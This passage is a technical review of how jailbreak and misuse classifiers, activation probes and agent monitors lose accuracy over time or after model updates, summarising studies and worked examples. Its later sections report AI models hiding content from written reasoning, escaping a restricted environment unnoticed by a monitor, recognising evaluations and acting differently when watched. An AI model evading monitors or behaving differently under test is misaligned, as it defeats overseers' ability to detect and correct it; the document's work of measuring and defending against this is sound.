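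### What drift does at a fixed threshold

Doctors who act on a predicted probability need it to be accurate. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of offering a biopsy to every patient whose predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many patients whose true risk is below 10% will have an unnecessary biopsy, however well the model ranks patients by risk.

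A detector with a frozen threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a misuse classifier's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless prompts and another centred on 3 for harmful prompts, each with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Later, a change in the input shifts every score by the same amount.

| Change in every score | AUC | False positive rate | Recall |
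|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.10% | 46% |
| Up by 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.48% | 66% |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.02% | 28% |

The upward shift would increase false alarms from 10,000 to about 48,000 per 10 million harmless exchanges. The downward shift is harder to notice, because reviewers would see fewer false alarms while the classifier missed more attacks. The December and January dates that Zahran and colleagues tested had a milder effect of this kind.

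If every score has moved by the same amount, the operator can restore the original error rates by moving the threshold. Recent harmless traffic is enough to set the new threshold, but it will not reveal attackers who have learned to lower only their own scores.

Calibration can also drift while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, as happens with prevalence drift. An operator therefore cannot tell from calibration drift alone whether the threshold needs to move, but can tell directly from recall and the false positive rate measured at the live threshold.

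### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Davis and colleagues tested their models on old records, so doctors acting on the predictions cannot have caused the drift. Once a hospital uses a model, doctors may prevent the deaths it predicts. Suppose a model puts 100 of 1,000 patients in a high-risk group with a 40% chance of dying and the other 900 in a low-risk group with a 2% chance. Both figures are correct under ordinary care. Doctors then give the high-risk group a treatment that prevents three quarters of the deaths.

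| | Ordinary care | Doctors act on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 40 | 10 |
| Deaths in the low-risk group | 18 | 18 |
| Observed ÷ expected deaths | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Share of deaths in the high-risk group | 69% | 36% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The model has helped save 30 lives, yet it now looks badly calibrated and not much better than chance. Retraining it on the new records could do harm, because the retrained model would predict a 10% risk for these patients and doctors might stop treating them.

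*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating the T-MACS model, predicts that using the model will reduce its measured performance by changing both the mix of patients and how predictors relate to outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues add that doctors may measure a model's inputs more carefully once they rely on it. More accurate measurements are good for patients, but they can distort predictions from a model built on the less careful ones.

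One remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random share of patients and measure their risk under ordinary care. A clinical rule of thumb is that a test should include at least 100 deaths, which in the example would require about 1,700 such patients. About 170 of them would be at high risk, and roughly 50 would die who would have lived if their doctors had seen the prediction. Withholding the output is easier to defend before anyone knows whether acting on it helps patients.

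Another option is to use a surrogate outcome, meaning an event that stands in for the one of interest. If doctors prevent deaths by moving patients to intensive care, an evaluator could count those transfers as well as deaths. But the model may cause some of the transfers. Kopanitsa's system A predicts transfer to intensive care and gives ward staff a list of high-risk patients to review. If staff transfer patients because they are on the list, the model will appear more accurate than it is.

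A third approach uses a causal model to estimate what would have happened without treatment. In the example, an evaluator who knows that the treatment prevents 75% of deaths can divide the 10 observed deaths by 0.25 to get the 40 that the model predicted. If the evaluator wrongly believes that it prevents 50%, the estimate is 20 deaths, and a calibrated model appears to predict twice the true risk. With real records, the evaluator must also account for why doctors treated some patients and not others, and some of those reasons may not be in the data.

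Misuse classifiers largely avoid this problem if reviewers label the request itself, because a request for working malware is harmful whether or not the classifier blocks it. The problem returns if the company counts only attacks that caused damage, since every successful block would then look like a false alarm. It can also affect agent monitors when the harm depends on what a blocked command would have done. In that case, the operator can run the command in an isolated copy of the system and observe the result, an option that medicine lacks.

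## Measuring how misuse classifiers lose accuracy over time

Researchers can test a frozen misuse classifier over time as they would a frozen clinical model, by measuring its performance separately in each later period. But the available records cover much less time, and attackers can lower the scores of harmful prompts while the scores of harmless prompts stay the same. Evaluators therefore need to track missed attacks and false alarms together, then find the cause of any decline.

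### Testing a frozen classifier period by period

1. Freeze the weights, the threshold and anything else that affects the score, such as the instructions to a language model that acts as the classifier.
2. Divide the later data into periods of equal length, such as months.
3. For each period, measure the false negative rate and the false positive rate at the frozen threshold.
4. Find the threshold that would have flagged a fixed share of that period's harmless prompts, such as 0.1%, and measure the false negative rate there too.
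5. Plot both false negative rates over time, with a 95% confidence interval around each point.

Step 3 gives the error rates the operator would have had. Step 4 makes the periods comparable, because a classifier can miss fewer attacks just by flagging more of everything.

A classifier's estimated false positive rate can be wrong from the first day of deployment. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, notes that developers often set thresholds on curated prompts, which can differ substantially from real chatbot traffic.

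If a classifier misses 5 of 100 independent attacks in a month, the 95% interval for its false negative rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The interval is wider if some attacks share a template. To account for this, an evaluator can draw templates at random with replacement, keeping each template's attacks together, and recalculate the rate. After a thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. For step 4, each repeat should also redraw the harmless prompts and reset the threshold.

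Each point on a plot of accuracy over time should cover only its own period, as *TESSERACT* recommends. Suppose recall is 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% in four successive quarters with equal numbers of attacks. A running average would end at 84%, although the classifier caught only 70% of attacks in the last quarter.

### The area under time

Malware researchers summarise such a curve in one number, the area under time (AUT). If P₁ to P_N are the scores in N successive periods, then

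AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (P_N₋₁ + P_N)/2] ÷ (N − 1).

For recall of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.925, 0.85 and 0.75. The AUT is the mean of these three averages, 2.525 ÷ 3, or 0.84. A classifier that never missed an attack would have an AUT of 1.

Very different histories can produce the same AUT. Recall of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 also gives 0.84, as do the original four scores in reverse order. The formula counts the first and last periods half as much as the others, even though the most recent result usually matters most to an operator.

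The Android classifiers Drebin and DeepDrebin had almost the same AUT over 48 months, 0.50 and 0.49. *TESSERACT* also calculated AUT for each year. DeepDrebin scored higher than Drebin in the second year (0.55 against 0.51) but lower in the third (0.35 against 0.39). Someone who planned to retrain every two years might reasonably choose a different classifier from someone who planned to retrain every four.

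The result also depends on the measure. Those figures use F1 scores, which change with the proportion of malware. Recall doesn't depend on that proportion, but it also doesn't count false alarms. When *TESSERACT* raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 95%, Drebin's AUT for recall rose from 0.39 to 0.75, but its false alarms over the 48 months rose from 3,201 to 48,891. For a misuse classifier, recall at a fixed false positive rate is a better measure.

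Even then, the AUT describes a single training period, so it is subject to the temporal luck that Chow and colleagues identified. When the MalScan classifier was trained on one year's data and tested on the next year's, its AUT was between 0.42 and 0.53 for three pairs of years and 0.83 for the fourth.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) also reports that a classifier's confidence can become less reliable while its accuracy holds up. This affects operators who send only the uncertain cases to human reviewers. The AUT is useful for ranking many classifiers, but it should accompany the full curve.

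### JailbreaksOverTime

Piet and colleagues ran this kind of test on jailbreaks. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They sampled 3,000 of the jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreak templates. They took another 900 from online forums and checked them by hand. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a chatbot.

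One study fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month of a ten-month dataset and tested it on the other nine months. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The study reports both figures at that rate, but its graph of the frozen detector shows the false positive rate also changing, so the graph may use a single fixed threshold.

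They also tried retraining the detector every week. One version learned from the correct labels for all earlier prompts. The other learned from its own classifications, with no new human labels after the first month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed.

| Detector | All nine months, 1% false positives | All nine months, 0.1% false positives | Last month, 1% false positives | Last month, 0.1% false positives |
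|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Averaged over the nine months, retraining the detector weekly on its own labels reduced misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The frozen detector appears to decline much less at a false positive rate of 1%. Comparing its 5.5% miss rate in the last month with its 2.0% miss rate over the whole period would exaggerate the decline, because the two figures use different false positive rates.

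The nine-month average of 4.2% has a margin of ±2 percentage points. Piet and colleagues calculated that margin from ten training runs with different random seeds, so it reflects random variation in training but not in the choice of jailbreaks. The last-month figures come from a single run. At ten sampled jailbreaks a day, the last month would have had about 300. If those were independent, the interval around 5.5% would be about 3% to 9%.

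The thresholds are also uncertain. If the harmless prompts are spread evenly, there are about 2,000 a month, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only two false alarms a month.

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label the next week's prompts correctly. Self-training was much less effective when Piet and colleagues started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The self-trained detector then could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, compared with 4.5% for a frozen detector. At 1%, it was slightly worse than the frozen detector even with weekly retraining.

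The self-trained detector also did poorly on unfamiliar methods. The dataset contains no examples from GCG or AutoDAN, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. The detector caught only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful answers from a model. A low miss rate over nine months of gradual change is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stay accurate after a sudden change.

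### How far the 2023 figures apply

Most of the drift in JailbreaksOverTime comes from a model of how people choose jailbreaks. The 3,000 sampled jailbreaks use 74 templates, an average of about 40 copies each. On average, half of the draws imitate novices who pick something popular, so a template's chance of selection depends on its votes so far. The rest imitate experienced users who follow trends, so the chance depends on how fast the template's votes are rising.

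A few templates came to dominate the daily samples as they grew popular. A single missed template that supplied 5% of the last month's jailbreaks could account for nearly all of the 5.5% miss rate. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than an interval calculated as if the 300 attacks were independent.

The sampling rule also affects when drift appears. Piet and colleagues excluded each template until the day its votes peaked, which they treated as the day it became widely known, though some people had presumably used it earlier. They also paired the templates with harmful questions at random, so the questions do not change over the year. A detector could catch some jailbreaks from the question alone, and the measured decline would then understate how much the templates changed.

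The harmless prompts and nearly all the jailbreaks also come from different websites, so part of the detector's accuracy may come from recognising the source, as happened with Android classifiers that learned to tell app stores apart.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. They also limited the dataset to handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that can be used with many harmful questions. Attackers who could test prompts against the detector would probably get more than 5.5% of them through. The study is good evidence that a frozen jailbreak detector can lose accuracy within months, but it does not establish how fast a current one would.

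### Evidence from 2026

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a misuse classifier for companies that use language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed the version released on 30 March 2026. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor. Between April and June, the classifier needed updates for 15 kinds of harmful prompt. An automated system that writes training examples and retrains the classifier handled 14, and staff handled the other.

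Ming and colleagues studied six of the 15 in detail and built test sets mainly from customer traffic. The table gives F1 scores for successive versions of the classifier.

| Type of prompt, in order of updates | Original version | Version just before its update | Version after its update | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
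| Misinformation that could cause injury | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Training on one type of prompt helped little with the others. Five updates aimed at other types raised the score for mathematical symbols from 0.58 to 0.69, and the update aimed at symbols raised it to 0.97. An operator who relied on an established benchmark such as Aegis, a public collection of safety prompts, would have missed this, because the original version scored 0.86 on it and the final version 0.88.

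The original version also made different kinds of error on different prompts. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. On role-play prompts, it caught 97% of harmful requests but flagged 67% of harmless ones, so a graph of missed attacks alone would have made it look excellent on these prompts.

These results do not give a rate of decay. Sangfor found the six types because they were causing errors, and the table omits everything the classifier still handled well. Some of the prompts may also have been in circulation before March. The original version could have done just as badly on them at release, in which case the low scores reflect gaps in its training data rather than a decline.

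Other recent work simulates the passage of time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) introduced real jailbreaks into a stream of prompts at a chosen moment. Its monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, but the paper states that it did not test naturally occurring change over time. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) cites Piet and colleagues as evidence that classifiers lose accuracy over time and replays benchmark prompts for its own experiments.

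### Toxic comments over time

Classifiers for toxic comments offer another comparison, using human-written comments with real dates. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on early comments from the Civil Comments dataset and set its threshold on older comments, where it aimed to catch at least 85% of the toxic ones. When tested on 6,500 comments from 2017, the frozen model caught 84.5% of the toxic ones.

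The decline in accuracy was small. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier was 1.2 percentage points higher in 2017 than in the older data. If half the comments were toxic in both periods, recall fell from about 87% to 84.5%. A standard measure of change in the text stayed far below its alarm threshold, even though identity attacks had become 3.3 percentage points more common.

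Xin and colleagues then updated the model with 800 recent comments. Recall was 85.0% when they chose the comments at random, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, and 87.8% when they favoured likely errors and uncertain cases. They reset the thresholds of both updated models on newer comments but not the frozen model's, so comparing the updated models with the frozen one does not isolate the effect of the new training examples.

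The published figure for toxic comments missed with the random update, 5.0% of the test set, also looks wrong. The frozen model's results indicate that half the test comments were toxic, so a recall of 85.0% would mean that missed toxic comments made up about 7.5% of the set.

A second experiment in the paper changed the dataset instead of the date. A model trained on Jigsaw comments caught 71.1% of the hate speech in DynaHate, a dataset people had written to expose classifiers' weaknesses. The share of comments that were toxic and missed rose by 13.1 percentage points, about ten times the rise in the experiment with 2017 comments. This is another reason to change one condition at a time.

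Both experiments provide little evidence about performance at the very low false positive rates that misuse classifiers need. The frozen model's results on the 2017 comments imply that it flagged about 21% of the harmless ones.

### Separating the causes of a decline

Recall can fall because attackers invent new methods or switch to old ones that the classifier handles badly, or because old methods become harder to detect. If the evaluator holds the false positive rate fixed, a change in harmless traffic can also lower recall. Mistakes in the labels, or changes to the policy behind them, can make any of these measurements appear to decline.

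Reweighting separates the first three causes but requires reviewers to sort the attacks into families. In this invented example, recall at the frozen threshold falls from 91% in March to 72% in September.

| Attack family | Share of March attacks | March recall | Share of September attacks | September recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 80% | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Encoded text | 20% | 75% | 40% | 70% |
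| New method | 0% | – | 20% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 91% | 100% | 72% |

The two old families are equally common in September. Giving them equal weight in the March data reduces March recall from 91% to 85%, so the new mix of old attacks accounts for 6 points of the drop. September recall on the same families, with the same weights, is 82.5%, a further loss of 2.5 points because encoded text became harder to detect. Including the new method reduces September recall to 72%, accounting for the remaining 10.5 points. Taking the steps in a different order would divide the 19 points slightly differently.

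Chow and colleagues use a simpler measure, family overlap, which is the share of later malware that belongs to families already in the training data. In the example, it would be 80%. New families steadily replaced old ones in the Android dataset where their classifiers scored lower, but not in the other one.

To measure how changes in harmless traffic affect a classifier, an evaluator can keep the attacks the same and change only the harmless prompts. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of March's attacks and flags 0.1% of March's harmless prompts, but flags 0.4% of September's. If adjusting the threshold to flag 0.1% of September's harmless prompts lowers recall on the March attacks to 82%, the change in harmless traffic has reduced recall by 8 percentage points. Relabelling the prompts from both periods under one policy will remove the effect of a policy change.

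None of these comparisons shows whether newer training data would help. To find out, the evaluator can train several detectors the same way on data up to different dates, then test each one on several later periods. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, gives the share of attacks missed at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each detector was trained on three months of data, with the same number of examples.

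| Last month of training data | April attacks | July attacks | October attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| June | – | 5% | 11% |
| September | – | – | 6% |

The top row shows that the March detector misses more attacks as it ages, reaching 18% in October. A newly trained detector misses 5% in April, 5% in July and 6% in October, so fresh training data would remove 12 of the 18 points in October. If the September detector had also missed 18%, the October attacks would be harder for a detector of any age to catch, or their labels would contain more mistakes, and retraining would not solve the problem.

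*DRIFT* (2026) tested three existing detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically to contact its operators. It trained each detector on data from a given year and tested it on each later year up to 2025. The false negative rate of all three rose sharply as the gap between the training and test years widened.

The last-month results from Piet and colleagues would fill one column of such a table. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. The self-trained detector probably did better because its data was newer, but it also had several times as much data. Training a detector on only the most recent month would show how much of the improvement came from using newer data.

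## Revalidating probes and agent monitors when the watched model changes

Misuse classifiers lose accuracy mainly because users and attackers change what they write, but an activation probe can lose accuracy as soon as the company running it updates the watched model. If the model and its system prompt stay fixed, a given conversation always produces the same activations, so the probe may keep working for years on similar traffic. A change to the watched model is therefore a better reason to retest a probe than the passage of time.

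### How an update breaks a probe

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two activations and the probe's score is the first of them. Lies produce the activations (2, 0) and honest statements produce (−2, 0), so the probe separates them perfectly. An update then moves lies to (0, 2) and honest statements to (0, −2). The old probe now gives both a score of 0, although they are as far apart as before and a probe trained on the new activations would separate them perfectly.

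An agent monitor that reads text does not fail in this way, because words keep their meaning when the model changes. It can still miss more misconduct if the new model writes down less of its reasoning or misbehaves in unfamiliar ways.

Companies also change a model without releasing a new one, by fine-tuning it or by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Even a different date in the system prompt changed the error rates of the probes that Zahran and colleagues tested.

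### What synthetic noise can show

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated model updates by adding noise to a language model's embeddings. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the original embeddings, froze it, and tested it on noisy ones. Its AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored only average confidence could have missed the failure.

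Under the paper's formula for random noise, the disturbance turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, whereas the abstract describes a turn of about one degree. The formula adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the combined error has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, on an embedding of length 1. The abstract's figure would be right if 0.02 were the length of the whole disturbance, and the classifier would then be extraordinarily fragile.

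The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding shifts in the same direction. This result is hard to interpret because a shared shift should raise or lower all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may produce different kinds of drift. For example, random noise moves each comment independently and so destroys information, whereas fine-tuning changes the model once and affects similar texts in similar ways. The experiment is good evidence that confidence is a poor warning sign, but it does not show how much accuracy a probe loses in a real update.

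### Probes before and after real updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured that loss directly. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them on the same prompts after twelve kinds of model update. Some updates quantized the model. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

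| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left with an AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, merged into the model or kept separate | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The 2,520 combinations are far from independent. Duan trained each probe five times on overlapping data, and the fine-tuned results come from only four training runs per model. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, so the merged and unmerged results largely duplicate each other. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this overlap, but 43% is not an estimate of how often a company's next update will damage a probe.

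AUC also understates the damage at a strict threshold. Across all the updates, the probes for harmful prompts lost a median of 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points of recall at a false positive rate of 1%. The recall figure is rough, because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so one or two of them would have set the threshold.

The probes in the main experiment read the activations at the end of the user's prompt. In a smaller check on 12 combinations, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Duan did not test a deception probe, but such probes have to read what the model writes, so the larger figure may be more relevant to them.

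Probes that detected personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for those that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that look unsafe. But Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, got a different result for the second kind. They used the same prompt collection, and one of their two models was also Qwen2.5-7B. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 on average. On a smaller Qwen model, the loss was 0.080 to 0.098. A developer therefore should not exempt a probe from testing just because the same kind of probe was stable in one study.

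The smaller Qwen model also lost 0.036 under one form of quantization, much more than Duan's median loss. Duan recommends full revalidation after any fine-tuning and a quick spot check after quantization, and this result supports the spot check.

### Repairing a probe and carrying it to another model

The information that a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Retraining needs labels, so Duan also tried a repair that uses none. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations.

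This repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed one. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, which would be too lenient for most operators. Typical results were better, with probes for harmful prompts returning to an AUC of about 0.955, compared with 0.951 before the update. These figures do not show whether the old threshold still gives the same false positive rate. Operators also need labels to measure the repaired probe's recall, even if the repair itself needs none.

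A map between two versions of one model is of less help when a company switches to a model with a different design, which may have a different number of layers and activations. Bakker and Louizos get round this by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. For a text x and an anchor a, they calculate the angle between the model's activations for each:

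angle = arccos[(g(x) · g(a)) ÷ (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(a)‖)],

where g joins the activations from every layer into one long list. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If two models find the same texts similar, a text will have similar angles in both, and a probe trained on the angles from one can work on the other. The operator only has to run the anchors through the new model once, without labels.

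The table gives AUC for probes trained on the model they monitor and for probes carried over from another model. The last two columns show models that the researchers did not use for development.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Carried over within the group | Carried over to Gemma-3-12B | Carried over to GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to a trivia question | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
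| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.82 | 0.78 | – | 0.52 |

Within the group, the carried-over probes kept 85% to 99% of the AUC above chance, depending on the task. The lowest figure was for unsafe replies, the task closest to a misuse classifier's. Outside the group, the same probes were much weaker on that task. The maths probe was close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the model did encode the information the old probe failed to detect. The unlabelled data would not have revealed this failure.

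Losses are also larger when measured as recall at a fixed false positive rate. In a related test where the model judged the safety of its own reply, carried-over probes reached an AUC of 0.84 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.94 for probes trained on the same model. At a false positive rate of 10%, recall fell from 82% to about 61%. Most operators need a false positive rate far below 10%.

The method also helped after fine-tuning. Anchored probes lost at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.042 on the smaller Qwen model, about half the loss of the ordinary probes or less. Part of the benefit may come from the anchored probes combining layers, since the ordinary probes each read only one. By the researchers' scoring, anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary ones in all but one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, losing up to 0.130.

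A company can reasonably use the old model's probe as a stopgap on the day it changes models, but it has to test the probe on labelled cases from the new model before relying on it.

### Why deception has no dated stream of examples

Harmful prompts from users are dated, and a reviewer can usually judge whether a prompt is harmful by reading it, but whether a model's statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

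Smith and colleagues describe a test prompt in which the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The answer would count as dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a simulated insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used to test linear deception probes.

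A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believed what it was told, it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) avoid the question of intent by targeting statements that a model believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do with their probe. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but point out that it still requires knowing what the model believes. They also describe an early version of one of the Kretschmar group's tests, which gave models a reason to answer a dangerous question wrongly. Gemma 3 27B often answered wrongly and then openly told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plans. Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that it was trying to deceive the user, and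 they warn that a test designed for one model may need checking and adapting before use on another.

When the watched model changes, a developer can reuse the labels on harmful prompts, but may not be able to reuse the labels on lies. If the new model is given a lie that the old model produced, it is only processing text that it didn't write. For a fair test, the developer has to let the new model produce its own answers and then label those.

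"Later data" can then mean three things for a deception probe:

- **New answers to old scenarios.** These show whether the probe survived the update, provided the new model did not see the scenarios in training.
- **Scenarios written after the cut-off date, run on the old model.** These show whether the probe works beyond the situations its developers had in mind.
- **Real incidents.** These have true dates, but there are few of them, and companies know only about the ones that something exposed.

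Running the old scenarios on both models first separates the effect of the new model from that of the new scenarios.

Developers sometimes label a statement as deceptive because the model's written reasoning shows that it is. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models but incomplete, because it labels a deceptive statement as honest whenever the written reasoning doesn't reveal the deception. The method also becomes less reliable as models write down less of their reasoning, and recall measured with these labels would not account for the missed cases.

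### How written reasoning has changed between models

Many agent monitors depend on the watched model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A new model can be less monitorable than the last one, so an unchanged monitor can miss more of what the model does.

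*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning might depend on the training methods companies used at the time, and that more reinforcement learning could make it less readable. The evidence was still reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little ability to control what their reasoning showed.

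By December, AISI's tests of newer models pointed the other way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives several of the figures:

- Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
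- When told to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so more successfully than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.
- In a simulated test of whether models could leave a restricted environment, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

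The 45% is the share of undetected successes among runs in which the model did not refuse to try. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected successes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% is not the monitor's false negative rate, because it also depends on the model's skill. A more capable model will succeed more often even if the monitor misses the same share of attempts. The test used the weakest of the simulated environments and a pre-release model without its safeguards. In the cases that required the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly every attempt.

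The other two figures measure what a model could hide, whether or not it does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls both imperfect proxies for monitorability. It found that better pretraining and some changes in model design improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over what the written reasoning shows. Since companies use all of these methods to improve their models, the researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor.

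OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, contains more direct evidence. On OpenAI's standard tests, the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

The trend may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its final output. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. This stage also changes the watched model, so any activation probes would need revalidation afterward.

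An evaluator can measure how much a monitor depends on written reasoning by applying it twice to the same agent runs, once with the reasoning and once with only the actions. In this invented example, the false positive rate is the same throughout.

| What the monitor reads | Recall on the old model | Recall on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and reasoning | 90% | 74% |
| Actions only | 65% | 64% |

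Access to the reasoning raised the monitor's recall by 25 points for the old model but only 10 for the new one. Recall from actions alone hardly changed, so most of the decline came from less informative reasoning. Adding the new model's transcripts to the monitor's training data might not help much, because the missing information is not in the text.

Published tools can help explain such a result. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. These scores do not cover reasoning that a model writes to mislead its reader. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite, so outsiders can run the same tests on successive models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought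 Monitorability* (2026) arranges five conditions for successful monitoring in a chain, with an indicator for each, and advises looking for the earliest condition that fails.

### When the model suspects a test

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from a well-known honesty benchmark looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger and newer models generally rated most of the prompts implausible, and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Asking about plausibility may have made the models more likely to rate prompts as implausible. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro only to guess the job of each prompt's writer, it often guessed an AI safety researcher for the benchmark prompts but rarely did for the real ones.

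AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

A validation set that worked for an earlier model can become useless if the new model suspects tests more often. Suppose a company has 200 test scenarios, and its models misbehave in 40% of runs when they don't suspect a test and 5% when they do.

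| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model suspects a test | 40 (20%) | 192 (96%) |
| Expected cases of misconduct | 66 | 13 |
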